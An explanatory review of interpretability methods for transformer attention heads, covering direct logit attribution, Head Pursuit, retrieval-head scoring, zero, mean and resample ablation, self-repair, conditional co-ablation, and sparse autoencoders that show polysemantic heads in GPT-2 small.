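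Luger and colleagues tested this by replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With Zambia's capital, Lusaka, it fell to 0.10. This fits the idea that the head avoids matching pairs. However, the median for 51 other African countries was only 0.27, so a mismatch with Zambia does not fully account for the original 0.87. Many of the head's other natural examples did not clearly fit the pattern, and some had nothing to do with places. The 98% result shows a real mechanism in the head, but it comes from sentences that the researchers designed to reveal that mechanism.

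## Reading what an attention head writes

A head's OV circuit determines what the head adds to the residual stream from the positions it attends to. In most descriptions of the transformer, a layer joins the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding the products, so researchers can study each head's output separately.

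Since single entries of this output have no special meaning, researchers compare the whole vector with the directions that the model uses to choose words. Let u_y be the row of the unembedding matrix for token y. The logit of y is the dot product of u_y with the final residual stream, and because the stream is a sum, each head accounts for one term:

direct contribution to y = u_y · output_i

Suppose that at "cabinet", in "The keys to the cabinet", a head's output has a dot product of 2 with the direction for "are" and −1 with the direction for "is". The head then raises the logit for "are" by 3 relative to the logit for "is", which multiplies the odds of "are" over "is" by e³, or about 20. Only differences between logits matter, because adding 5 to every logit would leave all the probabilities unchanged. This calculation leaves out the normalisation step before the unembedding and whatever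 later layers do with the head's output.

### Why attention weight is not enough

A large attention weight moves little information if the value vector is short. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of each token's weighted vector, ‖A_ij W_O W_V h_j‖, in BERT. For separator tokens, attention weight and value vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so short value vectors largely cancelled the heavy attention to these tokens. Rarer words also had longer value vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but a word's rarity was almost unrelated to the attention it received (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words through the OV circuit, an effect that is not visible in the attention pattern.

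Direction matters as well, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine all three factors:

c_ij = A_ij × (‖ṽ_j‖ / ‖output_i‖) × cos(ṽ_j, output_i)

Here ṽ_j is the value vector after multiplication by the output weights. For a single head, these contributions sum to one, and a negative value means that the token's vector points against the head's overall output. Suppose a head places 0.8 of its attention on a token whose vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 on a token whose vector has length 2 and points the same way. The output has length 0.08 + 0.4 = 0.48, and the second token contributes 83% of it.

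Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested several ways of scoring tokens by setting the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Predictions suffered most when the zeroed tokens were those with the largest contributions, and least when they were those with the largest raw attention weights. The main comparison left out attention sinks, so sinks alone do not explain the difference.

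The same attention pattern can also have different effects in different models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined models that process images and text. In models whose layers all attend to the full input, sinks in the image took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the output vector. In Gemma 4, by contrast, the sinks had value vectors of ordinary size, and the model depended on the sinks.

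### The logit lens

The logit lens multiplies a vector from the middle of the model by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens with the highest logits. Researchers first applied it to the whole residual stream to see how a prediction develops from layer to layer. They also apply it to one head's output to measure how much the head directly contributes to each token's logit, and they usually call this direct logit attribution.

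*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives an example from a transformer that solves Sudoku-like puzzles. One head attended to digits that were already in a particular group of columns. The projection showed that the head lowered the logits of those digits and raised the logits of missing digits, although the attention pattern alone might suggest that it copies the digits it attends to. Replacing the outputs of such heads with their averages removed the suppression, as expected from the projection.

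The logit lens assumes that a direction has the same meaning in the middle of the model as at the end, which is often false. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo model families. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the results made no sense before layer 21. The paper's alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer that makes the projected stream match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Like a probe, the tuned lens could learn a relationship that the model does not use.

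Another method needs no prompts. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) projects each token's unembedding vector onto the subspace defined by a head's weights and lists the tokens with the longest projections. This shows which tokens the head's weights are suited to writing, but the head may rarely write them on real text.

### Head Pursuit

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, extended the logit lens to many prompts at once and used the result to score each head's specialisation. Their procedure treats the rows of the unembedding matrix as a dictionary of directions, one per token, and finds a few that together reproduce a head's outputs:

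1. Run the prompts through the model and average the head's output over the tokens of each prompt. Stack the averages into a matrix H with one row per prompt.
2. Set the unexplained part R equal to H.
3. Choose the token y whose direction has the largest total overlap with R, that is, the largest Σ_p |u_y · R_p| over all prompts p.
4. Refit all the directions chosen so far by least squares, so that their weighted sums come as close as possible to the rows of H.
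5. Subtract this fit from H to get a new R, and return to step 3.

The refit is necessary because the directions overlap, so adding one changes the best weights for the others. The subtraction prevents near-duplicates. Suppose a head's output on a single prompt is (10, 1) and the dictionary contains "American" at (1, 0), "Americans" at (0.96, 0.28) and "German" at (0, 1). The logit lens scores "American" 10, "Americans" 9.88 and "German" 1, so "Americans" ranks second. Head Pursuit also chooses "American" first, but then subtracts its contribution, which leaves (0, 1). "Americans" scores only 0.28 against this remainder and "German" scores 1, so Head Pursuit chooses "German" second.

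Basile and colleagues applied the method to Mistral-7B, using trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The table compares the method's first five tokens for three heads with those from the logit lens. For the logit lens, they took the top five tokens on each prompt and kept the most frequent. Tokens that appear twice probably differ in a detail such as a leading space.

| Head and label | Head Pursuit | Logit lens |
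|---|---|---|
| Layer 25, head 14 (months) | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
| Layer 30, head 28 (numbers) | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |
| Layer 24, head 20 (nationality) | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |

These are selected examples, and the researchers supplied the labels. To rank all heads for a concept, they restrict the dictionary to a list of words for that concept, run the procedure (typically for 50 rounds) and calculate the share of variance explained. If the average output has been subtracted from H, and Ĥ is the final fit, this is

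specialisation score = 1 − ‖H − Ĥ‖² / ‖H‖²

The score measures selective response in what the head writes. It does not depend on the size of the output, so a head that adds almost nothing to the stream can score as high as one that contributes most of its layer's output. It also does not depend on the sign, because the least-squares weights may be negative, so a head that suppresses country names can score as high as one that promotes them.

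To test whether the scores predict a causal role, Basile and colleagues ranked heads by their scores for a list of country names and reversed the sign of the top heads' outputs while the model answered new TriviaQA questions. Reversing 8 heads, or 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced performance on questions whose answer was a country. Performance on other questions declined more gradually. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen by their average logit-lens score for country names reduced performance on both kinds of question equally, so those heads mattered to the task but were not specific to countries.

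The logit-lens comparison is more informative than the comparison with random heads, because random heads may write less. But reversing a head's sign is a stronger intervention than removing the head. If a head adds 2 to the logit of "France", removing it takes away 2, while reversing it takes away 4, so the head now lowers the logit by 2. The method also selects heads that write country names, so some loss on those answers is expected even if the heads don't help determine which country is correct.

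The method also worked in other settings. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which captions images, reversing 8 heads chosen for colours cut the number of colour words to 27% of the original, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed at 96%. Reversing 8 heads chosen by the logit lens did not change the number of colour words. The advantage over the logit lens was smaller for toxic language in Mistral-7B. Reversing 32 heads reduced toxic responses to 66% and 49% of the original on two sets of prompts, compared with 71% and 68% for logit-lens heads.

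### Retrieval heads and literal copying

Other methods start from a task rather than a list of words. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for heads that retrieve information from long texts. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in an unrelated text and asked a question about the needle. In one test, the needle was a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco.

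They count a head as copying a token if the token it attends to most is in the needle and is the same as the token the model is generating. The retrieval score is then

retrieval score = needle tokens that the head copies / all needle tokens

Wu and colleagues averaged this over about 600 tests per model. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, their threshold for a retrieval head, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Masking the top 50 heads, about 5% of the total, reduced every model's score on the needle test below 50, while masking random heads did much less damage. Without its retrieval heads, a model still wrote fluently but invented the answer, for example recommending the beach.

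Researchers still use this score, for instance in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026). But it treats a match between the attended token and the generated token as evidence of copying, without measuring the head's output. A head could attend to "sandwich" whenever the model generates "sandwich" without contributing to that choice. The score also misses any head that attends to one word and writes another.

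### Logit-contribution scoring

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, address both problems by splitting a head's direct contribution by source position. When the model generates the correct answer token y, the contribution from position j is

φ_j = A_ij × (u_y · W_O v_j)

The first factor comes from the QK circuit and the second from the OV circuit. The head's score for that token is its total contribution from the needle, minus its contribution from an average stretch of the remaining text of the same length:

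score = Σ_needle φ_j − (needle length / remaining length) × Σ_rest φ_j

The final score is the average over all correct answer tokens. The subtraction removes contributions that do not depend on position, such as a general tendency to promote common words.

Gema and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a head in layer 16 of Qwen3-8B, using invented numbers on a realistic scale. The answer is a character's name, "Yuki", and the needle takes up 12 of the context's 3,000 tokens. The head places only 0.08 of its attention on "Kiasma", the name of a museum in Helsinki, but that position contributes 1.3 to "Yuki". All 12 needle tokens together contribute 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the score is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47.

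An attention weight of 0.08 is small in absolute terms but 240 times what each token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. More importantly, the head attends to "Kiasma", a museum, and writes the name "Yuki". An earlier head may have copied the name into the residual stream at "Kiasma", much as information about Zambia ended up at the word "a" in Claude Haiku 3.5. This would not count towards the head's literal-copy score, because the token it attends to is different from the one it writes.

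The researchers scored heads on NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share few words with the needle, so the model has to connect them by meaning. The highest literal-copy score of any head was 0.97 on ordinary needle tests and 0.03 on NoLiMa. They then ablated the top heads from each method and measured ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 before ablation.

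| Heads chosen by | 5 heads ablated | 50 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Logit contribution | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Literal copying, ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Literal copying, NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The ablation replaced each head's query with an average query, so the head spread its attention almost evenly but still wrote something. This tests whether the model relies on the head attending to particular places, even though the scoring method's main innovation is about what the head writes.

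Part of the improvement over literal copying does not depend on reading the output. When Gema and colleagues kept the comparison between the needle and the rest of the text but replaced φ_j with the attention weight alone, ablating the top 50 heads reduced Qwen3-8B's score to 0.148, more than halfway from 0.337 to zero. Including the output worked clearly better on three of six models and about equally well on two. On the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, attention alone worked better when they ablated 20 or more heads. With 20 heads ablated, it lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for logit contribution.

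One could object that removing heads that raise the answer's logit must harm the answer, whatever the heads are for. Gema and colleagues responded by ablating the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as contributing to the answer mainly from outside the needle, and performance stayed near the baseline. This control is weaker than it appears, because a head that reads the needle and lowers the answer's logit would also get a negative score, and removing it should do no harm.

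Tests on other tasks are more convincing. Ablating the top logit-contribution heads left performance on simple arithmetic and recall of facts from training close to normal. On two other tests of long-text reasoning, ablating 50 heads reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 (MuSiQue) and from 0.62 to 0.20 (BABILong). Scores on ordinary needle tests also fell in five of the six models, so the heads are not specific to non-literal retrieval. On MuSiQue, the literal-copy heads mattered more than these heads in both Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1-32B.

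The results concern groups of heads. The researchers also tested heads one at a time by running the model without a usable needle and restoring a single head's activation from a normal run. In Qwen3-8B, only 2 of the 10 heads that ranked highest on this test were also in the top 10 by logit contribution. In Gemma-3-12B, 3 were. Other heads may compensate for the loss of one, so a high logit-contribution score does not show that a head is important by itself.

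### Heads that do not write words

Projecting onto the vocabulary works best for heads that promote or suppress words directly. A previous-token head, for example, may write information for a later induction head in directions that don't match any unembedding direction. Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding of large models mostly uses a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest available for communication between layers. A head that writes only to those other dimensions can be highly specialised and still score near zero on both Head Pursuit and logit contribution.

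This bias should favour late layers, whose outputs pass through fewer steps before the unembedding. In Qwen3-8B, the ten heads with the highest logit contributions were all in layers 29 to 34 of 36. Gema and colleagues repeated the scoring on Gemma-3-27B with a tuned lens, and the high-scoring heads were still mostly in late layers, although two were in layer 11. The heads identified by single-head tests on two other models were also mostly late. The pattern is therefore probably real in these models, but a tuned lens is still linear and cannot detect a head whose output affects the answer only after a feed-forward block transforms it.

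Head Pursuit also depends on a word list that the researcher chooses. When Basile and colleagues looked for sentiment heads in Gemma 3, they had to remove words that the model splits into several tokens, because otherwise the method selected heads that write individual letters unrelated to sentiment. A head that scores well for "countries" may write languages or football teams equally well, and researchers need to test those lists too to find out.

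A head's score depends on the choice of prompts because it is a share of the variance on those prompts. Suppose a head writes months along some directions and other things along directions at right angles to them. If months account for 9 units of variance on a set of history questions and everything else accounts for 1, the head's score for months is 90%. On a set of recipes, months might account for only 0.1 units and everything else for 1, so the same head would score 9%.

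## Removing heads to test what they are for

A head's attention pattern and output can show that it responds selectively to a feature, but testing whether the model uses the head for that feature requires an intervention such as ablation. The result depends on what researchers replace the head's output with and on how the rest of the model reacts.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers usually replace the head's output with zero (zero ablation), its average over a reference set of texts (mean ablation) or its value on another text (resample ablation).

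Suppose a head raises the logit of "are" relative to "is" by 3 at the word "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet". When the subject is singular, as in "The key to the cabinet", the head raises it by only 1. The head's output therefore has a constant part of 2 and a part that depends on the subject, which is +1 or −1. The table shows how each ablation changes the correct verb's lead over the wrong one, assuming the outputs of the model's other components stay the same.

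| Ablation | Replacement | Plural subject | Singular subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3 | +1 |
| Mean over a balanced set | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Resample, plural donor | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Resample, singular donor | 1 | −2 | 0 |

On plural subjects, zero ablation makes the head look three times as important as mean ablation does. On singular subjects, zero ablation makes the head look harmful, because it also removes the constant push towards "are". Resample ablation gives the same result as mean ablation here, but only when averaged over many donors.

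In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) point out a further problem with the constant part. Later components may depend on a head's average output, so setting the output to zero can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the feature. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy in practice and used mean ablation instead.

The result of mean ablation depends on the reference set. If every reference sentence had a plural subject, the average would be 3 and ablating the head would change nothing for sentences with plural subjects. Wang and colleagues had to avoid this problem when they studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One name occurs twice in all such sentences, and an average over them would preserve that clue, so they averaged over sentences with the same structure but three different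 names.

### How many heads a model can lose

In 2019, two studies tested how many heads a trained model needs. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zero-ablated heads in an English-to-French translation model and in a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The translation model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, has 96 heads. They removed these one at a time and measured the change in BLEU score, which rates overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. The score changed significantly for only eight heads, and for four of those it went up. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 96 tests at the 1% threshold they used.

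They then removed heads cumulatively, starting with those to which the model's loss was least sensitive. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% without a noticeable effect, but removing more made performance fall sharply.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed many more by letting the model adapt. They multiplied each encoder head's output by a gate and continued training the encoder with a penalty on open gates:

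loss = translation loss + λ Σ P(gate is open)

Raising λ closes more gates. In an English-to-Russian model, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score by 0.15 on the WMT benchmark. On film subtitles, removing all but four heads lowered it by 0.25.

The last heads to be removed mostly had recognisable attention patterns. Voita and colleagues called a head positional if its strongest attention went to the same relative position, in practice the previous or next token, at least 90% of the time. They called it syntactic if it found a grammatical link clearly more often than a fixed-position rule did. A third kind attended to the rarest words in the sentence. The subtitle model still had all these functions when 17 heads remained.

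This is reasonable evidence that the model needs these functions, but weaker evidence that the pruned heads were useless. As pruning went on, some positional heads also began to track grammatical links, taking over work from heads that had been removed. A ten-head encoder can therefore translate well even if the other 38 heads were useful before pruning. Voita and colleagues also identified the functions by looking mainly at heads that another method had ranked as important, so they could have missed specialised heads whose functions mattered less.

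Removing a specialised head may have little effect on a model, because another head may do the same job. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, showed this in a two-layer transformer that had to match an image to an earlier copy and repeat its label. Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads. Removing any one of them had almost no effect, except for the strongest, whose removal lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. But when the researchers removed all but the strongest, the model still got about 98% right, compared with 50% for guessing between the two labels it had seen. Singh and colleagues warn that removing heads one at a time can lead researchers to dismiss a head that does implement the function. Michel and colleagues allowed for this by describing most heads as redundant "given the rest of the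 model".

A large drop in performance after removing a head, however, does not show that the head has a single role. Ablation removes all of the head's output, and a score such as BLEU combines grammar, word choice and word order. When Michel and colleagues kept only the best head in the final layer of encoder-decoder attention, BLEU fell by 13.56 from 36.05. That layer supplies the decoder, which produces the translation, with information about the source sentence, so losing most of its heads could harm almost any aspect of a translation. Linking a head to one feature requires a comparison with other features, as in Basile and colleagues' test of country heads.

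### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A head's direct effect is what its output contributes to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. Its total effect is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the head and let all later layers recompute, so it also includes the head's influence on later components.

The two can differ in either direction. A previous-token head may have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because an induction head depends on it. A head can also have a large direct effect and a small total effect, if later components make up for its loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the difference as self-repair:

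self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Researchers replace its output with the one it produces on an unrelated text, which adds nothing to that logit, so the head's direct effect changes by −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair is a net figure. If the head had also been helping a later head to add 0.1, ablation would remove that as well, and the remaining components would have to add 0.4 to limit the drop to 0.2. A self-repair of zero could therefore mean that compensation and damage were equal and cancelled out.

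Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text in several model families, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. It occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the removed head's direct effect, so the model did better without that head.

Part of the repair came from the final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The new factor S′ is then smaller than S, and everything that remains gets larger. If no other component reacts, the change in the logit is

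(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

With an original logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and an S/S′ of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. A 2% rescaling therefore conceals 0.19 of the loss, although no other component has replaced the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as a rough guide. Zero ablation can have an especially large effect on the scale. When they zero-ablated a helpful head in Pythia-160M that was followed only by the normalisation step, the correct token's logit sometimes rose.

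Another part came from neurons that normally counteract the head's effect. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

Self-repair makes it hard to say how important a head is. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a high direct effect and perfect repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. Both descriptions are defensible, because the model uses the head when it is present but can perform well without it. Ablation alone measures only whether the model can perform well without the head.

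### Name-mover heads and their backups

The best-known example of self-repair is in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues found that the logit of "Mary" exceeded the logit of "John" by an average of 3.56 over many such sentences.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads that directly affect this difference. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on the three-name version, only along paths to the logits that bypass other attention heads. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero), which they called name movers, had a large positive effect. These heads placed an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". When the team simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the five tokens these heads promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

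These heads look specialised for copying the right name, judging by their attention, output and direct effect. But when Wang and colleagues removed all three heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads contributed much more after the removal, and the researchers called the eight strongest of these backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers. Two had attended to both names equally and copied both, one had favoured the first "John", and one had seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

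The word "backup" may exaggerate how distinctive these heads are, because Rushing and Nanda found that the heads also move names on ordinary text while the name movers are intact.

Two other heads lower the logit of "Mary" in the intact model. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains the stronger one, head 7 in layer 10. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", the head lowers the logit of "Mary" by less.

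McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and measured how much each later head's direct contribution rose. The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the total rise. The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so when the name movers are removed, they attend to it more and copy it.

### Conditional co-ablation

An ordinary ablation can miss a backup completely. Imagine a head that does nothing until the name movers fail. Removing it from the intact model has no effect, just like removing a head that never does anything relevant. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a score based only on a component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model cannot always distinguish the two. Their solution is to ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen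 set S, and to measure how much its effect grows:

growth = E(effect of removing the head after S) − E(effect of removing it from the intact model)

E measures the size of the change in the output as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability, averaged over prompts. If "Mary" and "John" each had a probability of 0.5, a shift of 2 in their logit difference would give E = 1. A backup head whose effect goes from no shift to a shift of 2 therefore has a growth of 1. Growth is 0 for a head that causes no shift either time, and also for a head that causes the same shift of 2 both times.

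Gong and colleagues took the three name movers as S and ranked the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small, treating the eight documented backups as the correct answers. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Ranking method | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ablation | Intact | 0.603 |
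| Best gradient-based score | Intact | 0.665 |
| Size of ablation effect | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect | Both | 0.941 |

The result depended on which heads they removed. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and effect on the output. Removing these sets instead gave an average AUC of 0.40, so the high score does not come from damaging the model in general. It does not come from normalisation either, since holding the scaling factors fixed raised that score to 0.983.

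An AUC of 0.941 still leaves some errors near the top of the list. Average precision, which is stricter when there are few correct answers, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for the best score from the intact model. Two scores other than growth in ablation effect can also find these backups. One, based on which heads are active together, reached an AUC of 0.93 without removing any heads. The other, the change in each head's direct contribution to the two names, reached 0.971, but it requires knowing which names to compare and closely resembles how Wang and colleagues originally found the backups.

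A second experiment tested whether the selected heads carry out the repair. On the prompts Gong and colleagues used, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The researchers then held groups of eight heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads could not respond to the removal. Holding the documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, compared with 0.90 for the eight heads with the highest growth and 0.27, with wide variation, for eight random heads. Some heads outside the documented list therefore probably also contribute to the repair.

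Gong and colleagues also tested whether these heads fill a gap in the known circuit, the set of heads supposed to explain the behaviour. They removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and compared the drops in logit difference. The drops differed by 0.47 when the circuit had no backups, and by 0.24 after they added the eight heads with the highest growth. In another test, the selected heads matched the documented backups less closely. Removing the name movers and the selected heads gave a logit difference 0.99 away from the result of removing the name movers and the documented backups. With random heads, the gap was not much larger, at 1.24, although the selected heads matched the model's full output distribution much better.

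Evidence from other settings is positive but weaker. In GPT-2 small, growth correlated positively with measured repair in 11 of 12 tests on four kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other models, induction heads chosen by growth completed a circuit better than random heads did. In five of those models, they also did better than the next-strongest induction heads.

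A small ablation effect is not good evidence that a head lacks a causal role, because the role may appear only when other heads are missing. To test for such a role, the researcher has to choose which other heads to remove, so the method can find the backups of a known group but cannot prove that a head has no role under any circumstances.

### Ablation as a dose

Conditional co-ablation finds heads whose effects grow after other heads are removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ask whether such heads change what they do at all, and argue that much apparent repair comes from counterweights. These are components that oppose a signal in the intact model in proportion to its strength, and so oppose it less when it weakens.

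To test this, they varied the strength of a signal instead of only deleting it. They paired each input with a partner that has the opposite answer. If a component has the value a on the input and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then replacing its value with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The normal value has a dose of +1, the midpoint has a dose of 0, and the partner's value has a dose of −1. For the invented head at "cabinet", a is 3 on the plural sentence, a′ is 1 and m is 2. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0, and resample ablation gives +1 or −1 depending on the donor. Zero ablation gives −2, which is more extreme than the −1 from swapping in the singular signal. On the singular sentence, zero ablation gives +2, twice the normal dose, which is why it seemed to help there.

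Ahmad and colleagues propose that a later component's contribution to the correct answer follows a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × λ

They call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay. Suppose a counterweight has a baseline of 0 and a slope of −0.4, so it contributes −0.4 in the intact model. Mean ablation of the head at "cabinet" removes 1 from the correct verb's lead, but the counterweight's contribution rises from −0.4 to 0, so the lead falls by only 0.6. The formula for self-repair gives 0.4, although the counterweight's baseline and slope have not changed.

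The researchers tested the idea in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied their signal and measured 81 later directions, such as individual neurons and parts of heads. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of these directions, and 52 of those were counterweights. That proportion may not be typical, because the researchers chose directions that write words related to truth or falsehood.

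The fitted lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at held-out intermediate doses. Smooth curves predicted the responses at those doses better, so the straight line is an approximation. It also fails beyond a dose of −1, where the response levels off.

Ahmad and colleagues swapped the signal in two of GPT-2 small's three name-mover heads and examined ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten responded linearly, each partly offsetting the change. The copy-suppression head had the strongest response, with a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next. Of the seven backup heads among the ten, five responded linearly, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13, and two showed no measurable response.

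This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding about attention, because a backup that attends less to a name when the name movers copy it more will have a negative slope, even if its own contribution is positive. But the counterweights may not account for all of the backup behaviour. Added together, the fitted slopes of the five backups predict that their combined contribution will rise by about 0.3 when the signal falls from normal to neutral. Gong and colleagues measured a rise of 1.11 in the backups' direct contribution, though the two studies removed different heads and measured contributions differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Ahmad and colleagues also accept that their results do not rule out heads that switch on only after an ablation.

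If they are right about most cases, a rise after ablation is poor evidence that a head is specialised as a backup, since any component that normally opposes the signal would show the same rise. The amount of repair also depends partly on the ablation method. Even mean ablation gave uneven doses in GPT-2 small, where 40% of the sentence pairs for one of the two name movers received a dose outside the range from −1 to +1. Measuring a head at several known doses avoids this problem and can show whether the response is gradual or sudden, which a single deletion cannot.

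## Heads that do several jobs

Ablation tests whether a model relies on a head for a task the researcher has chosen, so it cannot reveal jobs that nobody thought to test. Finding those jobs requires a more open-ended search, either through the features a head can write or through the places in ordinary text where it is active. Both approaches suggest that many heads are polysemantic, but the number of jobs researchers find depends heavily on how they define a single job.

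### Listing the features a head writes

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on whole attention layers. For each token, they concatenated every head's weighted sum of value vectors, Σ_j A_ij v_j, before multiplication by the output weights. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and each head's sum has 64 numbers, so the SAE's input has 768 numbers.

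Each SAE feature then has a direction d with 768 entries. The first 64 belong to the first head, the next 64 to the second, and so on. If d_k is the slice that belongs to head k, then

share of head k = ‖d_k‖ / Σ_m ‖d_m‖

If a layer had three heads and a feature's slices for them had lengths 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the first head's share of the feature would be 60%. Sorting a layer's features by one head's share gives a list of what that head writes. This method would not work on the layer's final output, because the output weights add all the heads' contributions into the same 768 numbers.

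Joining the heads also lets the SAE find features that several heads write together. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) instead gives each head of an image model its own encoder. Each learned feature therefore belongs to a single head, but a feature spread over several heads can appear only in pieces.

Kissane and colleagues checked the shares on an induction head in a two-layer model. The head's share was at least 60% for 586 features, and 450 of these behaved as induction features should. One of them, for example, fired on a token that "board" had followed earlier in the text. Only 3 of 500 features with a share below 10% passed the same test. The shares therefore identify the head's features fairly well, but counting a head's jobs still requires someone to decide which features belong together. This head has one job, induction, which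 the SAE split into hundreds of features, roughly one for each token to be copied.

The shares come from the SAE's weights, so they do not measure how often a feature is active. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues also report, in Anthropic's preliminary *Progress on Attention*, that the heads' contributions to such a feature vary from prompt to prompt. The features describe only what the layer writes, not why its heads attend where they do.

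### The 144 heads of GPT-2 small

Kissane and colleagues used these lists to inspect every head in GPT-2 small. For each head, an annotator looked at the ten features with the highest shares and judged whether they were related.

| Top ten features | Heads |
|---|---|
| All related | 14 |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 |
| In exactly two groups | 4 |
| More mixed | 118 |

The 14 heads in the first row plausibly have a single role each. One of them copies prepositions such as "with" and "from" that appeared earlier in the text, and another attends to the previous token. Kissane and colleagues conclude that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic.

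Kissane and colleagues warn that ten features is a small number and that sorting by share can hide a second job if the first is more prominent. If 5% of a head's features belonged to a second job, ten features drawn at random would miss all of them 60% of the time, and sorting could make this worse. They therefore treat ten related features as only weak evidence that a head is monosemantic, but a mixed list as enough to reject the idea, which is why they say "at least" 90%.

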